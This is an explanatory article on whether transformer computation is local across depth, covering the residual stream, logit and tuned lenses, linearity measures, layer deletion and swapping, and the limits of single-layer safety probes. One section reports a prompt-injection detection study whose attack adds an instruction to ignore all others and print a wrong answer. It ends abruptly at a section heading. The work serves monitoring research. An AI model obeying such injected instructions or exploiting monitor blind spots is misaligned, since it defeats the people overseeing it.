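# Is transformer computation across depth local enough for layer-by-layer monitoring?

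## What layer-by-layer monitoring assumes

Most current large language models are transformers, neural networks that process text in a fixed sequence of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer produces numbers that anyone with access to the model's internals can record. Some developers now monitor models with a small program that checks the numbers from one layer and flags, for example, a request for help with a cyberattack. Researchers record the same numbers to work out which parts of the network contributed to an answer. Both groups often examine one layer at a time or compare a layer with the next. This approach assumes that the computation is in some way local, so that what matters at a given depth is visible at that depth or comes from the layer just before. However, a model can be local in one of several senses and not in another.

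### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) describes step by step how each layer then updates the vectors of all tokens. Each update has two parts.

The first part, self-attention, moves information between tokens. It computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each token. It then scores each token's query against every token's key, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and gives the token the weighted sum of the values. A causal mask sets the weight on later tokens to zero, so each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. The second part is a feed-forward network, usually called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. It multiplies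 the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, an unembedding step converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: the stream does no processing of its own, and all layers communicate through it. The value of the stream at one layer is a state, and what one layer adds is that layer's write. If h_l stands for the state that enters layer l, and g_l for everything layer l computes from it (attention and MLP together), then

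h_(l+1) = h_l + g_l(h_l).

Applying this repeatedly gives

h_l = h_1 + g_1(h_1) + g_2(h_2) + ... + g_(l−1)(h_(l−1)),

so that a state is the token's starting vector plus every write so far. The formula leaves out a normalisation step at the entrance to each part, which, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain, amounts to little more than a rescaling once the input is fixed.

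Each layer adds its output to the stream, where it stays until another layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) cancel information by reading it and writing its negative. Addition also connects every layer directly to every earlier one. Layer 40 receives a sum that still contains what layer 3 wrote, and can read it without the 36 layers in between having to pass it on. Elhage and colleagues call these connections "virtual weights" and compute them by multiplying the earlier layer's output weights by the later layer's input weights. The architecture therefore does not favour connections between neighbouring layers, and any preference for them in a trained model is learned.

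*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains why the stream as a whole cannot be treated as linear, since removing one write changes later ones. If a vector v is added to the state at one layer, the state at a later layer will not simply be the old state plus v. Every MLP, normalisation step and attention layer in between runs on the altered input, and their writes change in ways that no simple rule predicts.

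### Four senses of "local"

The claim that a transformer's computation is local across depth could mean any of the following.

1. State sufficiency: the states of all tokens so far at one layer fix everything that later layers compute from them.
2. Similarity: states at neighbouring layers look alike.
3. Functional locality: a layer mainly uses what its near predecessors wrote.
4. Readability: a simple monitor can read what matters at the layer it watches.

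State sufficiency holds by construction in a standard transformer, because each layer computes its output using only the previous layer's states and weights that are fixed after training. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, call this the residual Markov property and prove it by induction over layers. To test it, they gave a small model the question "What language is spoken in France?" and replaced all its states at one layer with those from "What is the capital of Australia?" The model answered "Canberra" whichever of its 30 layers they chose, and its output probabilities matched those of the Australian question exactly. A second model, with 24 layers, behaved the same way. This result was almost guaranteed, since after the swap the remaining layers were repeating a calculation they had already done. It confirms that no hidden side channel exists,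 but it doesn't show which part of a state matters.

The property needs a few qualifications. The states must come with the positions of their tokens. When Qasim and colleagues rebuilt the attention keys from states alone in Gemma 3-4B, where 29 of 34 layers attend only to a sliding window of recent text, accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, about what guessing would give. The property must also be restated for architectures that carry information between distant layers outside the residual stream. Finally, when the model processes a new token, each lower layer attends to the earlier tokens' states at its own depth, so a record of layer 20 is incomplete until it includes the new token's state at that layer.

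The monitor has to read the stream at all tokens because a layer can store information at one token that a later layer moves to another. Suppose an early layer records a name at the third token of a prompt, and layer 10 uses attention to fetch it while processing the twentieth. Until layer 10 runs, someone who watches only the twentieth token may find no usable trace of the name, even though it is in the stream at the third.

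Information can be present in a state without being in a form that a probe could read or that a later layer uses. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, under common assumptions about initialization and training, two different prompts almost surely give the last token different final states. The paper also reports finding no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models. In the mathematical sense, then, one vector identifies the entire prompt, but this only requires that the vectors differ, by any amount and in any pattern. The paper's own method for recovering the text uses the states at every position, and an efficient method for a single final vector is left to future work.

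Because each layer adds its output to a running sum, the sums after neighbouring layers will be similar almost regardless of what the layers do. Suppose ten layers add vectors of equal size to a sum that starts at zero, and the vectors are all at right angles, so no layer repeats any part of another's work. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The sums after nine and ten layers share nine of their vectors, so their cosine similarity is √(9/10), or about 0.95. Between the first sum and the tenth, it is only about 0.32. Someone who compared only neighbouring sums would conclude that each layer does very little, even though every layer added something entirely new.

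In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) condense the similarities between the states of all pairs of layers into one number, which ranges from 1 if all the states are alike to the number of layers, L, if they are unrelated. They calculate that if the layers' writes have nothing in common, the measure equals 2L/(L+1), which is below 2 however deep the model is (1.94 for 32 layers). Fifteen of the sixteen language models they measured scored below this value, largely because real writes resemble one another to some degree. They caution against taking low values as evidence that models leave their depth unused, and their calculation supports this, because even a model whose layers all made unrelated writes would score below 2.

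Functional locality concerns what each layer uses, so testing it requires an intervention. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) describes skipping a layer, running the rest of the model on the altered stream, and recording how much each later layer's write changes. If skipping layer 5 changes the write of layer 30, the effect may have travelled directly or through any of the layers between. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) includes a narrower test, which subtracts layer 5's write from the input of layer 30 and recomputes only layer 30, so any change must come from a direct dependence on layer 5. A long-range link exists when a layer's write depends on what a layer several steps earlier wrote. If functional locality holds, such links are few or weak.

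How readable a state is depends on the observer as well as the model. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The simplest probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a state and checks whether the result exceeds a threshold. This works well if the property being tested corresponds to a direction in the space of possible states. Researchers call such a direction a feature, and it is active when the input has a certain property, such as being in French or mentioning a weapon. Barez and colleagues define the term more broadly to include shapes other than directions, but also require that a feature affect the model's behaviour.

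According to the superposition hypothesis, a model stores more features than its states have dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles, so the features can interfere with each other. In an extreme example, three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a two-dimensional space. If only the first is active, at strength 1, a probe along its direction reads 1. If only the second is active, at the same strength, the probe reads −0.5 when it should read 0. If all three are equally active, their vectors cancel and the state is zero. Superposition therefore suits features that are rarely active together. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the interference between any two directions can be far smaller, but there is also more to represent. Elhage and colleagues note that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers so far outnumber the residual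 stream's dimensions by about 100 to 1.

Superposition would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. It remains a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which such neurons appear even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Several layers may also compute one feature jointly, which is called cross-layer superposition. A probe at any one of those layers might then detect only part of the feature.

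### The interaction term for two layers

To say how far one layer's work depends on another's, one needs to separate what the later layer would have written anyway from what it wrote because of the earlier one. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, do this with a subtraction. For a layer i that comes before a layer j, and a state h that enters layer i,

d_ij(h) = g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h).

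The first term on the right is what layer j writes when its input includes layer i's write, and the second is what it writes when layer i is missing. Their difference is the interaction term, which is zero if layer j writes the same thing either way. The formula skips any layers between i and j.

Here is a case with a state of three numbers. Let h = (2, 0, 0). Layer i always writes (0, 3, 0). Layer j adds the first two numbers, subtracts 1, replaces a negative result with zero, and writes what it gets into the third place. Without layer i, layer j computes 2 + 0 − 1 and writes (0, 0, 1). With layer i it receives (2, 3, 0), computes 2 + 3 − 1 and writes (0, 0, 4). So

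d_ij(h) = (0, 0, 4) − (0, 0, 1) = (0, 0, 3).

If we start instead from h = (−4, 0, 0), layer j gets −5 without layer i and −2 with it. It writes zero both times, so the interaction term is zero. The weights and the virtual weight joining the two layers are the same as before. Whether the layers interact therefore depends on the input and can't be determined from the weights alone.

Kim and Lim divide the length of the interaction term by the length of layer j's write when layer i is present, which gives 3/4 in the first case. They warn that this ratio is not a share of the write. It would be 3, for example, if layer i reduced the length of layer j's write from 4 to 1. They extend the definition to three or more layers at once, but they mostly measure adjacent layers and say that this leaves the interaction between distant layers largely unmeasured. Across seven models, they found that pairs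 of layers with more similar states tended to interact less, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.66. Similarity therefore gives some information about interaction, but very little where the correlation is weakest.

### A value that waits nine layers

The four senses are easiest to tell apart in a model small enough to follow by hand. Suppose it has ten layers, and layer 1 writes the number 5 into one place in the stream, slot A. The number could represent any feature of the text. Layers 2 to 9 write into other slots and leave A unchanged. Layer 10 reads slot A, subtracts 2, replaces any negative result with zero, and writes the output, here 3, into the slot that determines the next token. Neither layer 10 nor the unembedding reads anything that layers 2 to 9 have written.

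The only functional link that matters in this model spans nine layers, from layer 1 to layer 10. Without layer 1, slot A would hold zero instead of 5 and layer 10 would write zero instead of 3, so the interaction term between the two layers is 3 in the deciding slot. Between any of layers 2 to 9 and layer 10, the term is zero. Comparing the states or writes of adjacent layers will not reveal this link. The model still looks local by three common tests. A probe that reads slot A finds the 5 in every state from h_2 to h_10, neighbouring states can be nearly identical, and layer 10 still finds the 5 and writes the 3 if layers 2 to 9 are deleted. The deletion shows that those eight layers were dispensable for this output, but not that the model works in short steps.

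The reverse can also happen. Suppose each of layers 2 to 9 moves the 5 to a new slot and clears the old one, which is possible if layers can erase as well as write. Every link then joins neighbouring layers, so functional locality is perfect. But deleting any one of these layers breaks the chain, and a probe trained to read slot A at h_2 finds nothing there at h_3. A monitor could still read the value at every depth, but it would need a separately trained probe for each layer.

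### What a monitor and a circuit analysis want to know

A monitor has to classify new text correctly, quickly and with little extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes combine the states of all the prompt's tokens at one fixed layer near the middle of the model into a single score. The model computes those states anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe itself. Findings from this work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. State sufficiency means that information from the prompt can reach later layers only through the states that such a monitor records. Readability determines whether a small probe can use the information in those states. Functional locality hardly matters for this kind of monitoring. In the ten-layer example,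 the probe on slot A is correct at every depth, regardless of which layer wrote the 5.

Monitoring is harder if the monitor has to flag what the model is about to do with a piece of information. The 5 in slot A looks the same whether layer 10 uses it or ignores it. Given the weights, the state at layer 5 determines which will happen, but working that out may require running the remaining layers. Small probes are attractive because they avoid that much computation.

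Circuit analysis is used to study how a model produced a behaviour. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe a circuit as a sparse subgraph of the model's components, such as attention heads and MLPs, that is responsible for a behaviour. Researchers usually judge a circuit by necessity (removing it should reduce performance) and sufficiency (it should reproduce the behaviour on its own). Since writes add up, any component can influence any later one, so the graph has to allow edges between distant layers. This takes a lot of computation. A 32-layer model has 31 pairs of neighbouring layers but 496 pairs in all, even before the layers are divided into heads and neurons. The 31 pairs would be enough if functional locality held. Otherwise, an analyst who looks only at neighbours will, in the ten-layer example, either find no path from layer 1 to the output or draw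 one through eight layers that were not involved.

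## Reading each layer and comparing it with the next

The simplest way to read a state is to convert it into a next-token prediction, as though the model ended at that layer. Doing this at every layer shows how the prediction develops. Researchers have also compared neighbouring states, measuring how similar they are and how well a simple formula predicts one from the other. Both methods make the changes across a transformer's layers look gradual, but this is weaker evidence of locality than it seems.

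### The logit lens

A model normally converts only its final state into a prediction, by normalising it and multiplying by the unembedding matrix W_U. The logit lens does the same to an earlier state:

LogitLens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(h_l)),

where softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to one. This amounts to leaving all the remaining writes out of the sum. *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 post by nostalgebraist, introduced the method on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in a version with 48 layers. The first few layers sometimes gave nonsense. After that, the top predictions were usually plausible, and they moved gradually towards the final one. After the words "GPT-3, an aut", for example, an early top choice was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive".

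A model could compute the same function if each layer rotated the state arbitrarily and the next layer's weights compensated, but the logit lens would then return gibberish. The post offers two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. A layer that adds to its input tends to preserve the coordinates, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over one big one. Neither reason guarantees that a model will use the same coordinates throughout.

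The logit lens works poorly on some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B in which the lens gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction at more than half the layers was often the input token. The lens was also biased. Averaged over a large sample of text, its predictions for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B differed from the model's final predictions by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. By comparison, the divergence between the final outputs of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models was 0.0068 bits.

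Belrose and colleagues give two causes. The writes the lens leaves out do not average to zero, so the state passed to the final layer's decoder is missing a constant offset. The coordinates also drift with depth, and a few dimensions with very large values can appear at one layer and dominate later states. In Pythia 12B, two such dimensions appear at layer 4.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects both problems by giving each layer a translator, made up of a matrix A_l and a vector b_l:

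TunedLens(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l h_l + b_l).

The vector replaces the average of the missing writes, and the matrix converts the layer's coordinates into those the unembedding expects. To train a translator, Belrose and colleagues froze the model, ran it on text and recorded the state at layer l together with the model's final prediction. The translator began as the identity, which leaves the state unchanged, so the tuned lens started out as the logit lens. They then adjusted A_l and b_l to minimise

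KL(p ‖ q_l) = Σ_v p(v) log[p(v) / q_l(v)],

averaged over tokens, where p(v) is the final probability of vocabulary item v and q_l(v) is the probability that the lens gives it at layer l. Suppose there are only two possible tokens and the model's final probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. If the lens gives 0.5 and 0.5, the loss is 0.53 bits. If training moves it to 0.8 and 0.2, the loss falls to 0.05.

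Each translator is trained to match the model's own prediction rather than the word that actually came next, so training doesn't reward it for learning facts about language that the model lacks. When the model's prediction is wrong, the lens is trained to reproduce the error. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of translators took under an hour on eight GPUs.

Belrose and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest of these models. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a prediction is choosing between. The tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens in every family, and its perplexity tended to fall with each successive layer. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), Paulo, Marshall and Belrose found the same steady fall in Mamba and RWKV,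 which have no standard attention but do add each layer's output to a running state. The steady fall therefore doesn't depend on standard attention.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the logit lens and the tuned lens on a 12-layer model over 204,800 tokens. After the first layer, the logit lens's top prediction was the correct next token 3.0% of the time, and the tuned lens's was correct 9.0% of the time. These rates rose to 10.8% and 19.0% after the seventh layer, and to 29.5% and 34.9% after the tenth. Both were 39.0% after the last layer. Results varied widely between tokens. "Lincoln" was the top prediction after "Abraham" at the first layer, while "second", in a sentence about the speed of light, became the top prediction only at the last layer.

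A translator also worked fairly well on layers near the one it was trained for. Belrose and colleagues found that the extra loss from using it on a different layer was smaller where the two layers' states varied in similar ways (a rank correlation of −0.78). A reader built for one layer may therefore still work on the next, but is less likely to work on a distant one.

A lens could predict the output well by using patterns that the model doesn't use. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the state that most affected the tuned lens, each at right angles to those already found. They then erased each direction from the model's states, by replacing its value with the average over the dataset, and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had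 a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model, which suggests that the lens relies on things the model uses. However, even the directions with the least effect on the lens had some effect on the model's output.

### Detecting prompt injection from the sequence of predictions

Belrose and colleagues also used the lens to monitor every layer for prompt injection, an attack in which untrusted text contains instructions meant to override the legitimate ones. They ran Pythia 12B on nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an added instruction to ignore all others and print a particular wrong answer. At each layer they recorded the log probability that the lens gave to each possible answer, then joined these numbers into one list per prompt. An outlier detector scored how unusual each list was. They fitted the detector only to normal prompts, so unlike a trained probe, it needed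 no labelled attacks.

For comparison, they ran the same detector on logit-lens predictions and also tried a single-layer method, which measures how far a prompt's middle-layer state is from those of normal prompts. The table gives each method's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random attacked prompt above a random normal one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The lens results use local outlier factor, the second of two outlier detectors they tried.

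| Task | Tuned lens, all layers | Logit lens, all layers | State at one middle layer | Model accuracy, normal → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 73% | 59% | 73% | 72.8% → 31.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 81% | 80% | 57% | 43.5% → 24.7% |
| BoolQ | 100% | 61% | 100% | 67.1% → 0.0% |
| MC TACO | 68% | 55% | 100% | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1 score) |
| MNLI | 100% | 100% | 100% | 54.3% → 0.0% |
| QNLI | 100% | 68% | 100% | 54.3% → 0.0% |
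| QQP | 100% | 79% | 100% | 60.7% → 6.5% |
| SciQ | 64% | 70% | 75% | 95.5% → 62.6% |
| SST-2 | 100% | 61% | 100% | 82.9% → 49.1% |

The tuned lens was perfect on five tasks, and in most of those the attack had almost completely succeeded. It did worst on SciQ, where the model still answered most questions correctly, and on MC TACO, where the model did not. The single-layer method tied with it on six tasks, beat it on two and lost on one, so following the prediction through all the layers gained little over examining one layer. This may be because the lens reduces each layer's thousands of numbers to a handful of answer probabilities, and Belrose and colleagues suspect that combining the two methods would work better. Every test prompt was either normal or attacked with the same kind of message, so the results don't show how often harmless but unusual text would cause a false alarm.

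### Do layers refine a guess?

The steady fall in perplexity fits a hypothesis called iterative inference, according to which each layer makes a small improvement to a running guess. If L is the prediction loss, then to a first approximation

L(h_final) ≈ L(h_l) + Σ g_j(h_j) · ∂L/∂h_j,

where the sum runs over the remaining layers j. A write lowers the loss if it points against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Belrose and colleagues measured the cosine between the two in Pythia 6.9B. At every layer it was negative at least 95% of the time, as the hypothesis predicts, and far more negative than chance would produce. They also found that deleting any one layer except the first did little harm.

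However, the cosine's absolute value never exceeded 0.05, so at most 0.25% of a write's squared length lay along the gradient. The cosine falls short of 1 partly because the gradient depends on the actual next token, which isn't available to the model when it makes its prediction. Even so, the measurement is consistent with layers doing a great deal besides improving the current guess.

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens to follow predictions through the layers of four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, over 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens in English Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers changed almost 80% of these early predictions. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models begin with statistical guesses and refine them as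 they gather context.

The lens itself may cause part of this pattern. If an early state contains little that a translator can decode, the translator's best prediction is the average distribution of text, in which common tokens dominate. Gupta and colleagues tested for one kind of bias by retraining a lens with the weight of the token "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" remained one of the most frequent early predictions. But *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 Anthropic paper, reports that in roughly the first third of a Claude model, the tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity. The tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the vector b_l, which is the same for every input. If the smaller models behave similarly, many of the early "guesses" are the lens's default output and give little information about what the layer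 has computed.

Gupta and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on the lens. They took the state at the answer position while Pythia 6.9B was classifying a film review as positive or negative, and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in later ones. The change came at about the depth where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options above everything else, which suggests that the lens was tracking a real transition. The two depths matched in three of the four models. In Llama 3 8B, the lens placed the transition too late, partly because it ranked "neutral", which was not an option, among the top choices.

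Predictions also settle at different depths for different tokens. In both Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers, words such as "the" first became the top prediction at around layer 5, and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20. When Pythia correctly recalled a fact that took three tokens to write, the first token emerged at around layer 27, the second at 20 and the third at 12. A monitor that reads predictions at a fixed layer will therefore read some after they have settled and others well before.

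The last layer does not always give the best answer. Building on work by Halawi and colleagues, Belrose and colleagues gave three small models example questions with wrong answers before the real question. The accuracy of the answers decoded from each layer peaked at 40 to 45% at an intermediate layer, then fell to chance by the final layer. The later layers were still refining the next-token prediction, but here they did so by copying the bad examples.

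### Content that is not yet a prediction

*interpreting GPT* includes an early sign that the logit lens misses some information. It gave GPT-2 a sentence that began "Sometimes, when people say plasma", followed by one that began "Other times, when people say". Where the second "plasma" was due, the lens showed the word only in the very last layers. The model must have stored the word somewhere to copy it, but not as a prediction at that position. Barez and colleagues describe similar cases in which the readout stays flat through the early and middle layers and converges only in the last few.

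Facts about people are another example. When a model processes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it retrieves much of its stored information about him at the token "Jordan", including basketball and Chicago, before the text has mentioned sport. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) uses this case to explain why information can be present in a state long before it affects the next token. "Basketball" is unlikely to come right after "Jordan", so a lens trained to predict the next word will probably not show it.

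Anthropic's paper introduces a method meant to find such content, the Jacobian lens. It replaces the translator with a matrix J_l that records how a small change to the state at layer l affects the final states at the same token and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The logit lens is the special case in which J_l is the identity (*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, 2026). The Anthropic team compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts that required an intermediate concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered these concepts best and the tuned lens worst. On two of the sets, where the next token was a full stop or a line break, the tuned lens recovered almost nothing. But the tuned lens was the best at predicting the model's output at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was generally the worst.

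The team also removed the direction that each lens assigned to the intermediate concept. On multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the others. But the Jacobian lens can identify only concepts that are single tokens, and its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the model.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, whose author replicated the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, attributes the tuned lens's weakness to its training. A translator fitted to the final prediction learns both what a state contains and what later layers usually compute from it. This can be misleading. In the ten-layer model from the previous section, layer 10 subtracts 2 from the number that layer 1 left in slot A. As long as the number is always above 2, a translator can do that subtraction itself. The tuned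 lens would then show the finished prediction from h_2 onwards, eight layers before the model starts to compute it, while the logit lens would show it only after layer 10.

An early forecast may be exactly what a monitor needs, but for circuit analysis it puts the computation at the wrong depth. None of the three lenses identifies the layer that supplied the information, because they all start from the state, which is a sum. Another model that passed the same number from layer to layer and ended with the same sum would produce the same readout.

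### How similar and how linear neighbouring states are

As the previous section showed, neighbouring states look alike even when layers add entirely new content, and they look more alike when the writes are small. Suppose a layer adds a write of length 1 at right angles to a state of length 10, so that all of the write is new. The cosine similarity between the old and new states is 10/√101, or about 0.995. In two dimensions, the state goes from (10, 0) to (10, 1), and a later layer that reads only the second number gets 1 instead of 0, however similar the two states are. If 30 layers in a row each add a write that is a tenth of the current state's length and at right angles to everything before it, the first and last states still have a cosine similarity of about 0.86.

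Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, asked how well a linear map, meaning multiplication by one fixed matrix, predicts the next layer's states. They collected the states of many tokens at two neighbouring layers, subtracted the averages and scaled each set to a total size of one, giving matrices X and Y. Their linearity score is

1 − min_A ‖XA − Y‖²,

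where A is the best possible matrix. A score of 1 means a perfect linear prediction. In models including GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM, the scores were close to 1, and the paper gives 0.99 as its headline figure.

The writes could be entirely non-linear and still give a score that high. If each write is a tenth as long as the state it is added to, and no linear map can predict any part of it, the best matrix just copies the old state. The error is then the write's share of the new state's squared length, 0.01/1.01, so the score is about 0.99. Razzhigaev and colleagues recognise this problem, and found that each layer's write was small compared with the stream. They also found that linearity dropped significantly when they subtracted each state from the next, which leaves only the write.

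In one experiment, Razzhigaev and colleagues found that similarity and linearity can move in opposite directions. They trained small models with an added penalty that pushed neighbouring states closer together in cosine similarity. Linearity scores fell at every layer, and average performance on a set of language tests rose, from 43.3 to 46.1 in a model with 650 million parameters. They suggest that the models compensated for the greater similarity by processing the states less linearly, but say this needs more study.

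Studies that look only at what a layer adds give mixed results. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) found that a linear map could not explain 30 to 60% of the variance in the feed-forward part of BERT, an older text-analysis model. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) found that individual MLPs in the middle layers of a more recent model were close to linear. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) scores each MLP's output on held-out data, leaving out the residual connection. It concludes that the degree of linearity comes from training, not from the architecture. A single linearity score for transformers in general would therefore mean little.

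*On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (Yoo, 2026) examines the part of each layer's update that simple maps miss. For each token, Yoo fitted a map from its state at one layer to its state at the next, using tokens with similar states and no information from the rest of the text. These maps captured the direction of each layer's update almost perfectly. Yoo then replaced the real next state with the map's prediction, ran the remaining layers and measured the change in the output. In four Pythia models, the average rank correlation between the map's error and the change in output was between 0.80 and 0.91, but in DistilGPT2, another small model, it was only 0.32. Yoo concludes that the most important computation is concentrated in the part the maps miss. The correlation alone doesn't establish this, because a larger error of almost any kind would tend to change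 the output more. It does show that a map can be right about most of an update and still miss something the output depends on.

Even a perfect map from one state to the next would not show functional locality. Each state still contains the earlier layers' writes, so a formula that predicts layer 30's write from the state could be using what layer 29 wrote or what layer 3 wrote. The only way to tell which is to change one of those writes and measure the effect on layer 30.

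## Deleting and swapping layers

Researchers can test whether a model needs a layer by skipping it and measuring how much worse the model gets. They can also swap two neighbouring layers. Trained transformers tolerate most of these changes. Depending on what the change removes, this tolerance may or may not show that no layer depends much on any other, or that each makes only a small local adjustment.

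### From image classifiers to transformers

The first deletion and swapping experiments used residual networks, image classifiers that, like transformers, add each block's output to its input. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted blocks one at a time from a trained 54-block residual network, and layers one at a time from VGG, an older design in which each layer receives only the previous layer's output. Deleting any VGG layer reduced accuracy to chance. In the residual network, deleting a block made a noticeable but modest difference only if it was one of the few that shrink the image. Error rose smoothly as they deleted more blocks or swapped more random pairs.

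They explain this by counting paths. Data can go through each block or around it, so n blocks give 2^n paths from input to output. Deleting one block removes half of them, whereas deleting a layer from VGG removes its only path. Deleting ten of the 54 blocks still leaves 2^44 paths, about a thousandth of the original number, and the error stayed at around 0.2. However, the paths do not contribute to the output independently, because a non-linear block processes the sum of everything that reaches it.

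Veit and colleagues also measured how much of the training gradient came through paths of each length. In a 110-layer network, most of it came through paths only 10 to 34 layers long, which they call shallow. A path through 20 of the 110 layers skips the other 90. On this account, much of the network's training relied on connections between layers that are not neighbours.

Belrose and colleagues repeated the deletion experiment on a transformer and believed they were the first to do so. They found that only the first of Pythia 6.9B's 32 layers was crucial.

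### What each intervention removes

Let h be the state that enters layer i, and let j be the next layer. Normally, the state after both layers is

h + g_i(h) + g_j(h + g_i(h)).

If we delete layer i, it is h + g_j(h). Subtracting the second from the first gives

g_i(h) + [g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h)] = g_i(h) + d_ij(h),

where d_ij is the interaction term defined in the first section. Deletion therefore removes two things at once: what layer i wrote, and the change this caused in what layer j wrote. A deletion can do great harm even if the two layers don't interact at all.

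If we swap the layers, the state after both is

h + g_j(h) + g_i(h + g_j(h)),

and subtracting this from the normal state gives

[g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h)] − [g_i(h + g_j(h)) − g_i(h)] = d_ij(h) − d_ji(h).

Here d_ji is the change in layer i's write when layer j runs before it. The writes each layer would make on its own cancel out, so a swap tests only whether the two interaction terms differ.

Interaction terms can be large and still cancel when two layers are swapped. Suppose the state is a single number and each of two layers adds a copy of whatever it receives. Starting from 3, the state becomes 6 and then 12. Without the first layer, the second would write 3 instead of 6, so half of what it writes depends on the first. Deleting the first layer therefore leaves a final state of 6 instead of 12, but swapping the two layers changes nothing, because both interaction terms are 3.

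A cleaner test would give both layers the same input and add both writes to it, producing h + g_i(h) + g_j(h). This differs from the normal state by exactly d_ij. All three formulas describe the state just after the pair. Later layers may enlarge or shrink the difference.

### Deletions and swaps at every depth

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of deleting and swapping layers in language models. It covers 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The main deletion and swap results come from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. The team deleted one layer or swapped one neighbouring pair at a time, ran each altered model on a million tokens of varied text, and compared its predictions with those of the original.

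Without retraining, the models kept 72 to 95% of their original top predictions. Changes near the first and last layers did most of the damage. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model and left the model's probability spread over very many tokens. Lad and colleagues regard this layer as an extension of the embedding, the step that turns tokens into vectors. Swapping the last two layers was about as harmful in some models, but the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. Changes to the middle layers did little harm, and swaps did less than deletions. Scores on three standard tests followed a similar pattern.

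Lad and colleagues think swaps are mild because some layers commute, meaning that their order makes no difference. The algebra suggests another reason, which is that a deletion removes the layer's own write and a swap does not. Swaps could therefore be milder than deletions even between layers whose order matters, as long as the layers' interactions are small compared with their writes.

The team also compared what the layers wrote before and after a swap, in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B. This is closer to a direct test of interaction. When layer j moves ahead of layer i, it writes g_j(h) instead of g_j(h + g_i(h)), and the difference between these is d_ij. The cosine similarity of the two writes was generally high, so most components wrote in much the same direction in either position. (Cosine similarity ignores any change in length.)

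In part of the first half of both models, however, a moved MLP's output was more like the usual output of the layer it had displaced than its own usual output. Lad and colleagues see this as evidence that neighbouring layers there have overlapping roles. In the second half, moved MLPs kept writing in their usual directions, nearly at right angles to their neighbours' outputs, which suggests they are more specialised. In Pythia, attention heads in the second half became more sensitive to their position, while in GPT-2 they became more redundant. How much a layer depends on its neighbour therefore varies with depth, component and model.

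### Four proposed stages

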